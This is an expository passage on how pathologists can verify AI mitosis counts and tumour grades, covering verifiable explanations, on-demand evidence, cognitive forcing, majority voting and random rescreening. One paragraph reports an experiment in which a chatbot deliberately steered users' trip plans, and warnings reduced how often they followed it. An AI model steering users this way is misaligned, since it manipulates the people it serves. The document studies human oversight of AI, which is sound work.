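Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is a general problem. They claim that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which doesn't make the answer much easier to check.

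Their main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow it and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. The person can then accept the correct routes and spend time only on the mazes where the AI failed. Even if the AI is less accurate than the person on average, the two together can do better than either alone, which researchers call *complementary performance*.

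Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. By their classification, the explanation enabled verification in five, all of which showed complementary performance. Of the 24 where it did not, 21 showed no complementary performance, and in the other three, people did as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, knowing how the experiments had turned out. An independent classification made before looking at the results would be stronger evidence.

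An image patch from xPath is like the route through the maze, in that finding a mitosis takes a long search but checking one takes a few seconds. A drawn route can prove that a way out exists, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, four genuine mitoses in one block prove that the count is at least four and the tumour is at least grade 2. But no list of patches can prove that a tumour is grade 1, because that depends on what is absent from the rest of the tissue. In all three xPath errors, participants chose too low a grade.

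Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the AI says which one is closest. Drawing the route to that exit doesn't help much, because the person needs to compare it with the routes to the other two. Similarly, a reviewer can confirm the mitoses in xPath's densest block but can't tell from that block alone that no other block has more. The heatmap helps, and a tool could also list the second and third densest blocks.

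People can verify an answer only if they can recognise a correct one. Pathologists are better at recognising mitoses than prominent nucleoli or small cells, so an interface that makes one criterion easy to verify may not help with another.

On this view, faithfulness matters less than it first appears, because a reviewer can count a clear mitosis in a patch even if the network detected it for a bad reason. Fok and Weld limit this argument to single decisions. They accept that explanations of the AI's process can help developers find faults and users learn when to distrust a system, as the participant who noticed the neutrophils did.

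Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, take a broader view. They treat an explanation as information and ask how much it could improve a decision. Let R(X) be the average score of an ideal decision-maker who has all the available information X about each case, and R(∅) the score of one who knows only how common the disease is. The most that any explanation could add is:

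R(X) − R(∅)

In an example based on chest X-rays, this came to about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the score obtained without any information about the patient. Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the case information and the AI's prediction, because the software computed the explanation from them. Explanations can help real people because people don't extract everything from the information they have. A whole-slide image is a good example, since a patch contains nothing that isn't already on the slide, but finding that patch could take hours.

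By this measure, an explanation can be valuable if it changes the probability that the answer is right, even if it doesn't settle the question. Fok and Weld allow for some of this, since they describe verification as a matter of degree, but Guo and colleagues' method assigns value to weaker evidence. In their X-ray example, showing a similar earlier case conveyed more about the disease than LIME or SHAP, two common methods that score how much each part of the input influenced the prediction. All of these explanations conveyed far less than the full information about the patient.

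Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which included explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

### Similar past cases as evidence

*Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents PathSearch, a system that finds earlier slides resembling the current one. It was trained on 6,926 slides paired with their pathology reports. PathSearch summarises each slide as 16 sets of numbers, called tokens, and compares them with the tokens of every slide in the archive. Every slide has the same number of tokens, so comparing a large slide takes no longer than comparing a small one.

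Four pathologists from three medical centres, with three to 16 years of experience, tested the system on 50 slides. They checked 25 slides for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes and graded liver cancer on the other 25. A month later, they judged the same slides again in a different order, with the five most similar earlier cases for reference.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with PathSearch | Agreement alone | Agreement with PathSearch |
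|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer grade | 51% | 81% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | 85% | 91% | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Average | 68% | 86% | 0.33 | 0.63 |

The agreement figures are Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

Liver grading improved by 30 percentage points, close to the 27-point gap in the xPath study, and all four pathologists contributed to the gain. However, the design makes the cause hard to identify. Everyone worked alone first and with PathSearch second, so some of the gain could come from seeing the slides twice, although the month's break should have reduced that effect. More importantly, the pathologists could have simply followed the earlier diagnoses instead of comparing the tissue. In a separate test on the lymph node slides, the most common diagnosis among the five closest matches was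 correct 84% of the time, so a pathologist could do quite well by adopting it without looking closely at any of the images. A third condition that showed only the most common diagnosis would have separated the effect of following diagnoses from that of comparing tissue.

Agreement needs similar caution, because pathologists who see the same five cases may agree more even if those cases are poor guides. If the cases came from the hospital that supplied the test slides, the pathologists may also have learned that hospital's grading habits. This could help where a guideline is vague, but the improvement might not carry over to a hospital that grades differently.

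Confidence rose for every pathologist on both tasks, including the one whose accuracy on the lymph nodes fell from 92% to 88%. The fall is only one slide out of 25, but it shows that similar cases can make someone more confident without making them more accurate.

For meningioma, a similar case would help most with the loosely defined features. A reviewer who is unsure whether some nucleoli are prominent could compare them with examples that experts had already classified. It would help less with the mitotic count, because the reviewer needs to examine the cells of the tumour being graded. A tool should also show who diagnosed the earlier case and which edition of the WHO guideline they used, since some old grades would be different today.

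### Citations and written rationales

Newer systems use language models to write explanations, often with references. *PathLoop* (2026) includes a component that checks a proposed diagnosis against a library of 43 reference pages on different tumour types. It lists which expected features are supported and which are missing, then either passes the diagnosis or returns it for revision. Every claim comes with a word-for-word quotation from the library.

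Quoting a guideline lets the reviewer check the rule, but not whether the tumour meets it. Suppose the system writes that a tumour is grade 2 because it has five mitoses, and quotes the guideline's threshold of four. The reviewer can quickly confirm the threshold, but still needs to see the five cells to check that they are in mitosis.

*PlanPath* (2026) connects its answers to the slides more directly. It stores each observation with an identifier so that a reader can trace an answer back to the observations behind it. Before answering, the system checks whether it has covered enough of the tissue, whether the evidence is good enough, whether it found what the question required and whether the locations are consistent. If it runs out of slides or computing budget before meeting all four conditions, it marks the answer as low-confidence and based on insufficient evidence. The coverage check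 is particularly relevant to grade 1 because that grade depends on what the search did not find. The check's value depends on how well the system recognises tissue features, since it can cover an entire slide and still miss a mitosis.

Written explanations can also be persuasive when they are wrong. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a model's answers to competition maths problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. With 152 judgements in each condition, the difference is too small to show that justifications did harm, but there is no sign they helped. In a larger test with AI raters, justifications from more accurate models tended to be less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because those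 models' wrong answers were harder to spot. Changing the style of the justifications didn't solve the problem, but adding outside information, such as a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem, did help.

People do better when they can compare the explanation with its source. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged factual claims with help from an AI. All of them could see the evidence, and some also saw a written explanation of the AI's verdict or its uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with the same design, some participants spotted the AI's mistakes by checking its explanation against the evidence. The overall effect was modest, though. Participants reported using the explanations 55.5% of the time when the AI was right and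 48.1% when it was wrong.

A more basic difficulty is that the evidence in a rationale may have had little influence on the answer. *PathoArgus* (2026) tested this with 483 groups of four questions about whole-slide images, changing the evidence supplied within each group so that a model that followed it would have to adjust its answers. GPT-5.6, the most accurate of 20 models, answered 57% of the individual questions correctly but got all four right in only 19 groups (3.9%). If its errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 11%. Newer models may do better, but accuracy on single questions is a poor guide to whether a model's answers depend on the slide.

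Developers could run a similar check on a meningioma tool by replacing a patch that contains a mitosis with one that doesn't and seeing whether the count, the grade and the written explanation all change. In xPath, the count and grade would change because the software calculates them from the detections. If a language model writes the grade and the explanation together, neither is guaranteed to change. It would be safer to let the rule calculate the grade and have the language model describe the result, with a link from each sentence to the place on the slide that supports it.

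## Showing evidence only when the reviewer asks

A link from a finding to the tissue helps only if the reviewer follows it. Developers therefore have to decide what appears on the screen at once and what stays hidden. Suppose the AI has found four mitoses and suggests grade 2. The tool could present this in at least four ways:

- It shows the grade, the count and pictures of the four cells as soon as the case opens.
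- It shows the grade and the count, and the pictures appear when the pathologist clicks.
- It shows only the slide, with a button that reveals the AI's count and grade.
- It shows only the slide until the pathologist has recorded a count and a grade, and then reveals the AI's.

*On-demand evidence* is evidence that stays hidden until the reviewer asks for it, such as pictures that appear only after a click. xPath works this way. A tool can also hide the AI's advice, but that is a separate choice, which affects whether pathologists form their own opinion before they see the AI's.

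### For and against hiding evidence

In 1996 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave designers a rule for displaying large amounts of data: overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand. Online maps, for example, show motorways first and street names only when the user zooms in. The main argument for the rule is that people have limited attention. If a slide has 60 suspected mitoses and the tool shows ten similar cells for each, the reviewer faces 600 extra pictures, most of which do not affect the grade.

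Showing more evidence might also falsely reassure a reviewer who hasn't read it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) discusses research suggesting that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without evaluating the explanation itself.

The main argument against on-demand evidence is that reviewers have to know when to ask. They are most likely to open the evidence when a finding already looks odd. A plausible mistake, such as a count of five when the correct count is four, gives them no reason to click.

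People also differ in how much they ask to see. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), 810 people judged whether statements about food were facts or myths, and could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer and explanation. Their choices varied with how they usually made decisions. Two pathologists using the same tool on the same slide may therefore differ greatly in how much they check.

### How often pathologists opened the evidence

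In *Majority voting of doctors improves appropriateness of AI reliance in pathology*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) recorded how pathologists used on-demand evidence. The 32 participants, from ten US medical centres, were 12 neuropathologists, six general pathologists, ten residents and four medical students, who had a 45-minute training session first. They marked mitoses in the 48 meningioma images from the team's earlier mitosis study.

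Participants first marked the images without AI, in early 2023. Each then received a report, available for two weeks, showing where their marks differed from the correct answers. After a three-month break, they marked the same images with AI. The team randomly flipped and rotated the images and shuffled their order to make them harder to recognise. Participants, especially the trainees, may still have retained some learning from the first round, so any improvement may not be due entirely to the AI.

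In the second round, the AI drew a box around each suspected mitosis. Participants could switch the boxes on and off and choose among five sensitivity settings, with higher settings showing more doubtful cells. A warning on the screen reminded them to rely on their own judgement. Right-clicking on a box opened an evidence card with four parts:

- a saliency map
- a probability and a "trust score", which reflected how much the AI's output varied under small random changes
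- a bar chart that divided the probability among the stages of normal division, abnormal division and no division
- ten similar cells from a labelled collection that also included images in a second stain

Three of the 32 participants left the AI off for almost every image, and the team excluded them from the analysis. On average, the other 29 switched it on at least once for 99% of the images but opened the evidence card for only 14.54% of the AI's recommendations. They kept the card open for an average of 4.31 seconds, which is enough to glance at a saliency map but hardly enough to compare a cell with ten others. Fourteen people never opened a card. Four opened it for more than half of the recommendations, and they account for nearly half of the 14.54% average, if not more.

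Gu and colleagues suggest that time pressure outweighed the benefit of the explanations. Participants may also not have needed the card, because the box already showed them where the cell was and they could judge it by looking. Much of the card was information about the AI, which the pathologists who tested xPath had found less helpful than pictures of the tissue. People might use a link far more if it took them to a cell they hadn't yet seen.

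The experiment didn't test a card that was always open, so the results can't show whether constant display would have been better. However, they do show that developers can't assume reviewers have checked evidence just because it is one click away. A sensible compromise is to display the few pieces of tissue that determine the grade, such as four small pictures for a tumour with four reported mitoses, and leave the saliency maps and scores behind a click.

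### What a majority vote adds and what it costs

After the second round, Gu and colleagues simulated group decisions. For each group size, they drew 100 random groups of participants and kept the cells that more than half of each group had marked.

| Who marked the cells | Precision | Recall | Real mitoses marked, out of 88 | False marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with AI | 0.824 | 0.817 | 72 | 15 |
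| Majority of three with AI | 0.902 | 0.843 | 74 | 8 |
| Majority of five with AI | 0.924 | 0.850 | 75 | 6 |
| Majority of nine with AI | 0.934 | 0.850 | 75 | 5 |
| AI alone | 0.961 | 0.841 | 74 | 3 |

The last two columns are rough conversions from the average precision and recall.

The AI alone did better than the average participant did with its help. Fifteen of the 29 participants beat its recall, but only about 14% beat its precision. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the AI's scores come from a cut-off the team chose for best performance. More than half mostly used the highest sensitivity, so they had more false boxes to reject. The participants probably still did better than they would have alone, since people in the earlier study averaged 0.750 for precision and 0.667 for recall on the same images without AI.

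As in the earlier study without AI, voting removed false marks more effectively than it recovered missed mitoses. Some participants accepted the AI's false detections, but most of those detections got votes from less than half of the group. Recall barely rose after the third voter, presumably because people who use the same AI miss many of the same cells.

The evidence for groups of three is weaker than the table suggests, because their gains in precision and recall over a single reviewer were not statistically significant. Groups of five or more had significantly better precision, but the significance test overstates the certainty because it treats the 100 random groups as independent, when they were all drawn from the same 29 people.

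Voting also takes time. With AI, participants spent an average of 23 minutes and 9 seconds on the 48 images, not significantly less than the 25 minutes and 25 seconds they had spent without it. Three reviewers would need about 69 minutes in total. In the extra 46 minutes, voting would remove about seven false marks and add about two real mitoses, or roughly one improvement every five minutes, not counting any delay in getting three people to look at the same case.

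It takes less work if two pathologists mark the cells and a third judges only those on which they disagree. Research teams already label training images this way. The outcome is the same as a full vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. A hospital could save more time by voting only on cells that might change the grade, such as those in a tumour with four reported mitoses. Gu and colleagues similarly propose small groups for clear cases and larger ones where the AI is unsure or people often make mistakes.

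### Making people think before they see advice

Without being told to, eight of the 29 participants in the mitosis experiment kept the AI's boxes off for more than three quarters of the time and switched them on briefly for each image. Some tools build in a similar habit through *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision, for example with a checklist or a compulsory pause, so that the person thinks it through.

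Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea online with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them. In a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate, a mistake that people could notice by looking at the photograph.

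The study tested three forcing designs. In the first, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In the second, they gave their own answer before seeing the suggestion, and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a confidence figure when the AI was unsure, and others had no AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

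| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the three forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers. Even so, 48% of answers repeated the AI's mistake, down from 64%, and people did much worse than those who had no AI. The designs did not differ detectably, so it is unclear whether a button works better or worse than a wait.

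Forcing made almost no difference across all the questions, which suggests that it also led people to reject good advice. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. If those rates stayed the same with a better AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was wrong less than about one time in five. That threshold is very uncertain because it depends on a small difference. A hospital might also accept some extra mistakes to catch the AI's most dangerous errors.

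People handled the AI's errors best with the designs they trusted and liked least, according to correlations between ratings and performance. The average ratings differed little. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, people gave the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the others 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. However, they found the forcing designs significantly more complex. A hospital that chooses software by staff preference could end up with the version that helps staff catch fewer errors.

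Doctors may be more patient than online volunteers. Riva, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, thinks professionals in high-stakes work may put up with designs that most people would abandon. But *Who Does What?* points to research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and to "alert fatigue" among physicians, who stop paying attention when software interrupts them too often.

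The benefit also varied with *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys difficult thinking. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into two halves by this measure and looked at the questions the AI got wrong. In the high-scoring half, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, which named both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. In the low-scoring half, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both halves improved by similar amounts at the easier task of spotting the ingredient to remove. Forcing may therefore help most people when the error is visible, but only some people when finding the right answer takes more work.

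Forcing has since failed in a setting closer to medicine. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) studied 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with recommendations from a biased AI. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports that three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition. One possible explanation is that people can check advice about a meal against its photograph, but cannot tell from a patient's details whether that person will become violent. Thinking longer helps only if there is something to check the advice against. If that explanation is right, forcing should work better for mitoses than for loosely defined features such as prominent nucleoli.

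Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran a trial in which 150 people planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them. Without any intervention, people followed the steering 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the others. Each group had only 30 people, so requiring a response may still have helped or hurt a little, but the results give no reason to prefer it.

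Hiding part of the evidence to make people think has a similar problem. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct mistakes in short texts. An AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and least likely with a full one.

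Changing the form of the advice may be a gentler alternative. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead, their decisions stayed unbiased. A grading tool could show "four mitoses in this area" before it shows "grade 2". The effect would probably be smaller, because a pathologist who knows the WHO rule can work out the grade immediately.

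### When looking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, though not always consciously. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, many people will accept the AI's answer without doing either. Reviewers who skip the evidence are therefore not necessarily lazy or too trusting.

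They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes like the one in Fok and Weld's argument. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In small and medium mazes, showing the route did not reduce how often people accepted wrong answers. It did in the largest mazes, 50 squares a side, because following a route there was much easier than solving the maze. The team had predicted a benefit in the medium mazes too, so the theory predicts the direction of the effect but not exactly how hard a task must be for it to appear.

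The other studies varied the effort of checking and the reward for correct answers. Routes that were easier to check reduced over-reliance more than harder ones, such as a written list of turns. Higher pay also reduced over-reliance. Participants in these experiments were careless at least partly because of the situation, which designers can change.

A simple formula captures the main idea. Opening the evidence is worthwhile when

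p × s × L > c

where p is the chance that the finding is wrong, s is the chance that the reviewer would spot the error, L is the cost of letting it through and c is the cost of looking.

The AI in the mitosis experiment had a precision of 0.961, so about 4% of its marks were false. If checking a mark takes five seconds and the reviewer would spot half of the false ones, 100 checks take 500 seconds and catch two errors, or about four minutes per error. That time is worthwhile for a tumour with exactly four reported mitoses, where one false mark can change the grade, but not for a tumour with 12.

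The sum looks very different when the AI is rarely wrong.

| False findings | Share of errors the reviewer would spot | Looking time per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 | Half | About 4 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half | Nearly 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | One in ten | Nearly 14 hours |

Spending three hours to prevent one wrong grade may still be worthwhile, but it won't feel that way to the pathologist doing it. A pathologist who opens the evidence for 20 findings a day would catch an error about once every 100 working days, and skipping a look would almost never cause harm. In a network of 100 such pathologists, the same habit would catch about one error a day in less than three hours of combined work, but no individual would see that result. After months without finding a mistake, reviewers may also look less carefully, which moves them towards the bottom row of the table and makes looking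 seem even less worthwhile.

Checking evidence takes the reviewer's time, while most of the harm from an error falls on the patient. Developers can reduce this mismatch by making evidence easier to check when it matters most. When a finding is close to a threshold, the tool could open the evidence automatically, so that the reviewer saves no effort by skipping it. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

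A reviewer who looks at the evidence may also reject a correct finding, a risk the formula leaves out. Suppose this happens with 1% of correct findings. If 40 findings in 1,000 are false and the reviewer spots half of them, checking all 1,000 removes 20 errors and adds about 10. If only one in 1,000 is false, checking them all removes half an error on average and still adds about 10. Reviewing everything would then make the AI's results considerably worse, even though the reviewer accepts 99% of correct findings.

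One solution is to require a second pathologist to agree before a rejection takes effect. If the two judged independently, they would wrongly reject about 0.1 correct findings per 1,000 and rightly reject about 0.25 false ones, so checking would again correct more errors than it caused. In practice, pathologists misjudge some of the same difficult cells, so the improvement would be smaller, but the second pathologist would need to review only about ten findings per 1,000.

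## Checking for what the AI missed

Reviewers who concentrate on the AI's evidence list can overlook what the AI missed, as the three xPath errors showed. Checking the list may even make a count less accurate, because false alarms partly offset misses in the AI's raw count, and a careful reviewer removes the false alarms but leaves the misses.

### A grade 3 tumour that looks like grade 2

Suppose ten high-power fields contain 22 mitoses, two more than grade 3 requires. The AI finds each one with probability 0.841, its recall in the experiment where Gu and colleagues tested on-demand evidence. Assume that it misses cells independently and raises no false alarms. On average it reports 22 × 0.841 = 18.5 mitoses. It reaches the threshold of 20 only if it misses two or fewer:

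P(0, 1 or 2 missed) = 0.841²² + 22 × 0.159 × 0.841²¹ + 231 × 0.159² × 0.841²⁰ ≈ 0.02 + 0.09 + 0.18 ≈ 0.30

In the other 70% of cases, the AI suggests grade 2. The reviewer opens every flagged cell, finds that all of them are dividing and confirms the wrong grade. If reviewers also wrongly reject 5% of real mitoses, the chance of reaching a count of 20 falls to about 15%.

The result depends heavily on recall:

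| AI's recall | Average count when there are 22 mitoses | Chance of reporting at least 20 | Chance of reporting all four when there are four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 15.0 | 1% | 22% |
| 0.841 | 18.5 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 21.1 | 94% | 85% |

The last column applies to the threshold between grades 1 and 2. Even an AI that finds 96% of mitoses would grade about one in seven tumours at that threshold too low if they met no other criterion. In practice, misses also tend to cluster, for example where the scan is out of focus, so the AI will miss no mitoses in some tumours and many in others.

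### Recall on unfamiliar slides

The 0.841 figure comes from one hospital's meningiomas and one scanner. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test, a 2025 competition called MIDOG. Its images came from several scanners and covered 122 human, dog and cat tumours of 12 types, including human meningiomas. For nearly every tumour, the organisers took three areas of two square millimetres each: a hotspot, a random area and an area full of cells that resemble mitoses. The table gives averages across the competing systems.

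| Area | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspot | 0.805 | 0.682 |
| Random | 0.614 | 0.685 |
| Many look-alikes | 0.400 | 0.662 |

The systems missed about a third of the mitoses in every kind of area. Precision varied far more between areas, partly because the random and look-alike areas contained fewer real mitoses. At the hotspot rates, a system would flag about 15 of 22 mitoses plus three or four false alarms, for a total near 19. A perfect check of the flagged cells would lower that total to 15.

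A hospital that installs such a tool would soon notice poor precision, because its pathologists would have to reject the false alarms. Poor recall would be harder to notice, because they have nothing to reject when the tool misses something. Good results in hotspots are also weak evidence of good results on the rest of the slide. Across the competing teams, hotspot scores correlated only weakly with scores in the look-alike areas (0.36, not statistically significant). Aubreville and colleagues advise against using these systems on whole slides unless someone has validated them on a wider selection of tissue.

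Teams submitted their systems in 2025, and newer systems may do better. Combining several models, a common way to improve a detector, raised F1 by only 1.5 percentage points on average.

### Lowering the detection threshold

With a lower cut-off, a detector reports more real mitoses but also more false alarms. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off in *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath*. NaviPath is a tool that guides pathologists around a slide, and the team tested its detector on eight scans of canine breast tumours. The last two columns below convert their results to a slide with 22 mitoses.

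| Cut-off | Precision | Recall | Real mitoses reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.703 | 0.650 | 14 | 6 |
| Lower | 0.216 | 0.85 | 19 | 68 |

The reviewer would have to examine about 66 more cells to find four or five more mitoses. At five seconds a cell, that would take five and a half minutes. Most pathologists who tried NaviPath accepted the extra work and kept the sensitivity high. Missing a mitosis may be serious enough to justify the time, but many false alarms can also make people careless about the real ones.

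A lower cut-off helps only with cells that the detector gave borderline scores. A mitosis scored close to zero will stay off the list at any practical setting. A tool could limit the extra work by showing borderline cells only when they might change the grade. At a reported count of 18 or 19, for instance, it could display the next ten candidates below the cut-off.

### Heatmaps and guided navigation

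A reviewer can read a heatmap in seconds, but xPath's mitosis heatmap shows only the mitoses the AI detected. If the AI misses a cluster, the map shows nothing there, and the reviewer may take that as evidence that the area has no mitoses. A heatmap based on a different signal is more useful for finding misses. If the Ki-67 slide shows intense activity where the mitosis heatmap shows none, the pathologist has a reason to check that area.

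NaviPath recommends where to look by combining the number of cells, the number of detected mitoses and the output of a separate model, which estimates from a lower magnification whether an area is likely to contain mitoses. That model found only 42% of the areas it should have flagged. NaviPath draws boxes at three scales. The largest is about 2.5 millimetres a side, the next is roughly one high-power field and the smallest surrounds a single cell.

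Gu and colleagues tested NaviPath with 15 pathology professionals from five medical centres in two countries, 13 of whom were residents. Each person assessed one canine breast tumour with an ordinary slide viewer and a different one with NaviPath.

| | Ordinary viewer | NaviPath | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Average recall | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Time per slide | 10 min 27 s | 13 min 8 s | – |
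| Real mitoses in the areas viewed, per minute | 0.7 | 1.7 | – |

NaviPath more than tripled recall and nearly doubled precision compared with the ordinary viewer. It did not shorten the session, but the areas people visited with it contained 1.2 mitoses per field, against 0.17 with the ordinary viewer. Gu and colleagues think this higher concentration was the main reason recall improved, because people tend to miss things they rarely encounter.

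The small advantage over the AI alone could be due to chance, and the higher sensitivity that most participants chose may also have contributed. More importantly, the team calculated the AI's scores only within the areas that each person visited with NaviPath, so mitoses that the AI missed elsewhere on the slide did not lower its scores.

With NaviPath, participants rarely looked for those mitoses. They jumped from one recommended area to the next, moving the view sideways a median of once per slide, compared with 95 times with the ordinary viewer.

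This made their routes more consistent, which helped on one slide. Three people using the ordinary viewer took very different routes across it, and all three skipped a piece of tissue with dense mitoses. Of three others who used NaviPath, two examined that tissue. But if an AI fails to recommend such an area, reviewers who follow similar routes will probably all miss it, whereas if they choose their own routes, at least one may find it. Gu and colleagues suggest that doctors look over the slide and form an impression before using the AI to test it.

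### An independent look and a second reader

The independent look that they suggest can be valuable even if the pathologist is worse than the AI at finding mitoses. In the team's earlier experiment without AI, the average participant found 66.7% of them. Suppose such a person marks the ten fields in the example before seeing the AI's findings. If the two miss cells independently, the share that at least one of them finds is

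1 − (1 − 0.667) × (1 − 0.841) = 0.947

The expected number of mitoses found rises from 18.5 to 20.8, and the chance of finding at least 20 rises from 30% to 89%.

Marking ten fields takes about five minutes at the pace of that experiment. The pathologist would also add about five false marks, so someone has to judge every cell the pathologist and the AI disagree on. The true gain would be smaller than calculated, because some cells are difficult for both people and software. The calculation also covers only ten fields, and on a whole slide the pathologist may choose the wrong ones.

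The order matters because the benefit comes from the pathologist searching independently, and once the AI's boxes are on the screen, the pathologist's eyes go to them. The software should save the pathologist's marks before it shows its own, so that nobody can quietly revise them.

A second reader needs another five minutes for ten fields, and finding someone adds a delay. Voting among pathologists who used the same AI barely improved recall, so the second reader should work without the AI. A majority vote also discards a mitosis that only one person noticed, so to find misses, the hospital should look again at anything that even one reader marked.

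### Random checks and the rule of three

All these methods direct attention to places that someone or something already considers suspicious, so they don't show how often the AI misses mitoses in the rest of the tissue. To measure that, a reviewer has to examine a random sample of that tissue.

Suppose a share p of the fields without any AI marks contains a missed mitosis. The chance that n random fields include none of the affected ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

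(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: if n random samples contain no misses, the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Random fields, all clean | Upper limit on the share of fields with a miss | Time at half a minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 30 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 2 hours 30 minutes |
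| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 hours |

If 60 randomly chosen fields contain no missed mitoses, a 5% upper limit on the share of fields with misses still allows about 90 such fields on a slide with 1,900. Four missed mitoses can be enough to change the grade, depending on where they are. If they are clustered in four neighbouring fields, a random sample of 60 fields has only a 12% chance of including any of those four.

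A random check is therefore a poor way to protect one patient, but it works much better for measuring the AI's misses across many patients. Checking ten random fields in each of 300 cases takes pathologists about five minutes per case and gives a sample of 3,000 fields. A hospital could compare the results before and after it changes its scanner or updates the AI. If the sample contains a miss, the rule of three no longer applies. One miss in 60 fields, for example, raises the upper limit to about 8%.

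The rule also assumes that the checker will recognise every missed mitosis. If checkers spot only two-thirds of them, checking 60 fields is only as informative as checking 40, and the limit rises from 5% to 7.5%.

Even an accurate result is easy to misread. Suppose 40 fields on a slide contain one mitosis each, and the AI finds 20 of them. Only about 1% of the unmarked fields contain a miss, yet the AI has missed half the mitoses. A report should give both figures, because the first figure will nearly always look good when mitoses are rare.

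### What cervical screening learned about rescreening

Cervical screening has dealt with the same problem for decades. In a Pap smear test, a clinician takes cells from the cervix and a trained technician searches the slide for abnormal ones. Most slides have none. If the technician reports an abnormality, the slide goes to a pathologist, but without a further check, nobody looks again at a slide the technician reads as negative.

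News reports about poor laboratories in the 1980s helped persuade the US Congress to pass a law on laboratory standards in 1988. Its rules require laboratories to have a qualified person re-examine at least 10% of the cervical cases that technicians read as negative, to detect errors in both examination and reporting.

CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997), from the US public health agency, explains how rescreening can measure a laboratory's miss rate. In its example, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, and a second look at the other 980 finds five more. The false-negative rate is

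5 / (5 + 20) = 20%

Only 0.5% of the negative results were wrong, but the laboratory missed a fifth of the abnormal slides. The CDC treats a miss rate above 20% as a possible sign of a problem and estimates that manual screening cannot get the rate below about 5%.

The sample has to be random to give a meaningful rate. In one study that CDC lists, reviewers re-examined 17 negative slides from women who later had serious abnormalities or cancer, and found clear abnormalities in about 65% of the slides. In studies of random or consecutive slides, the figure was 2% or less. A targeted review helps explain errors but greatly overstates how common they are.

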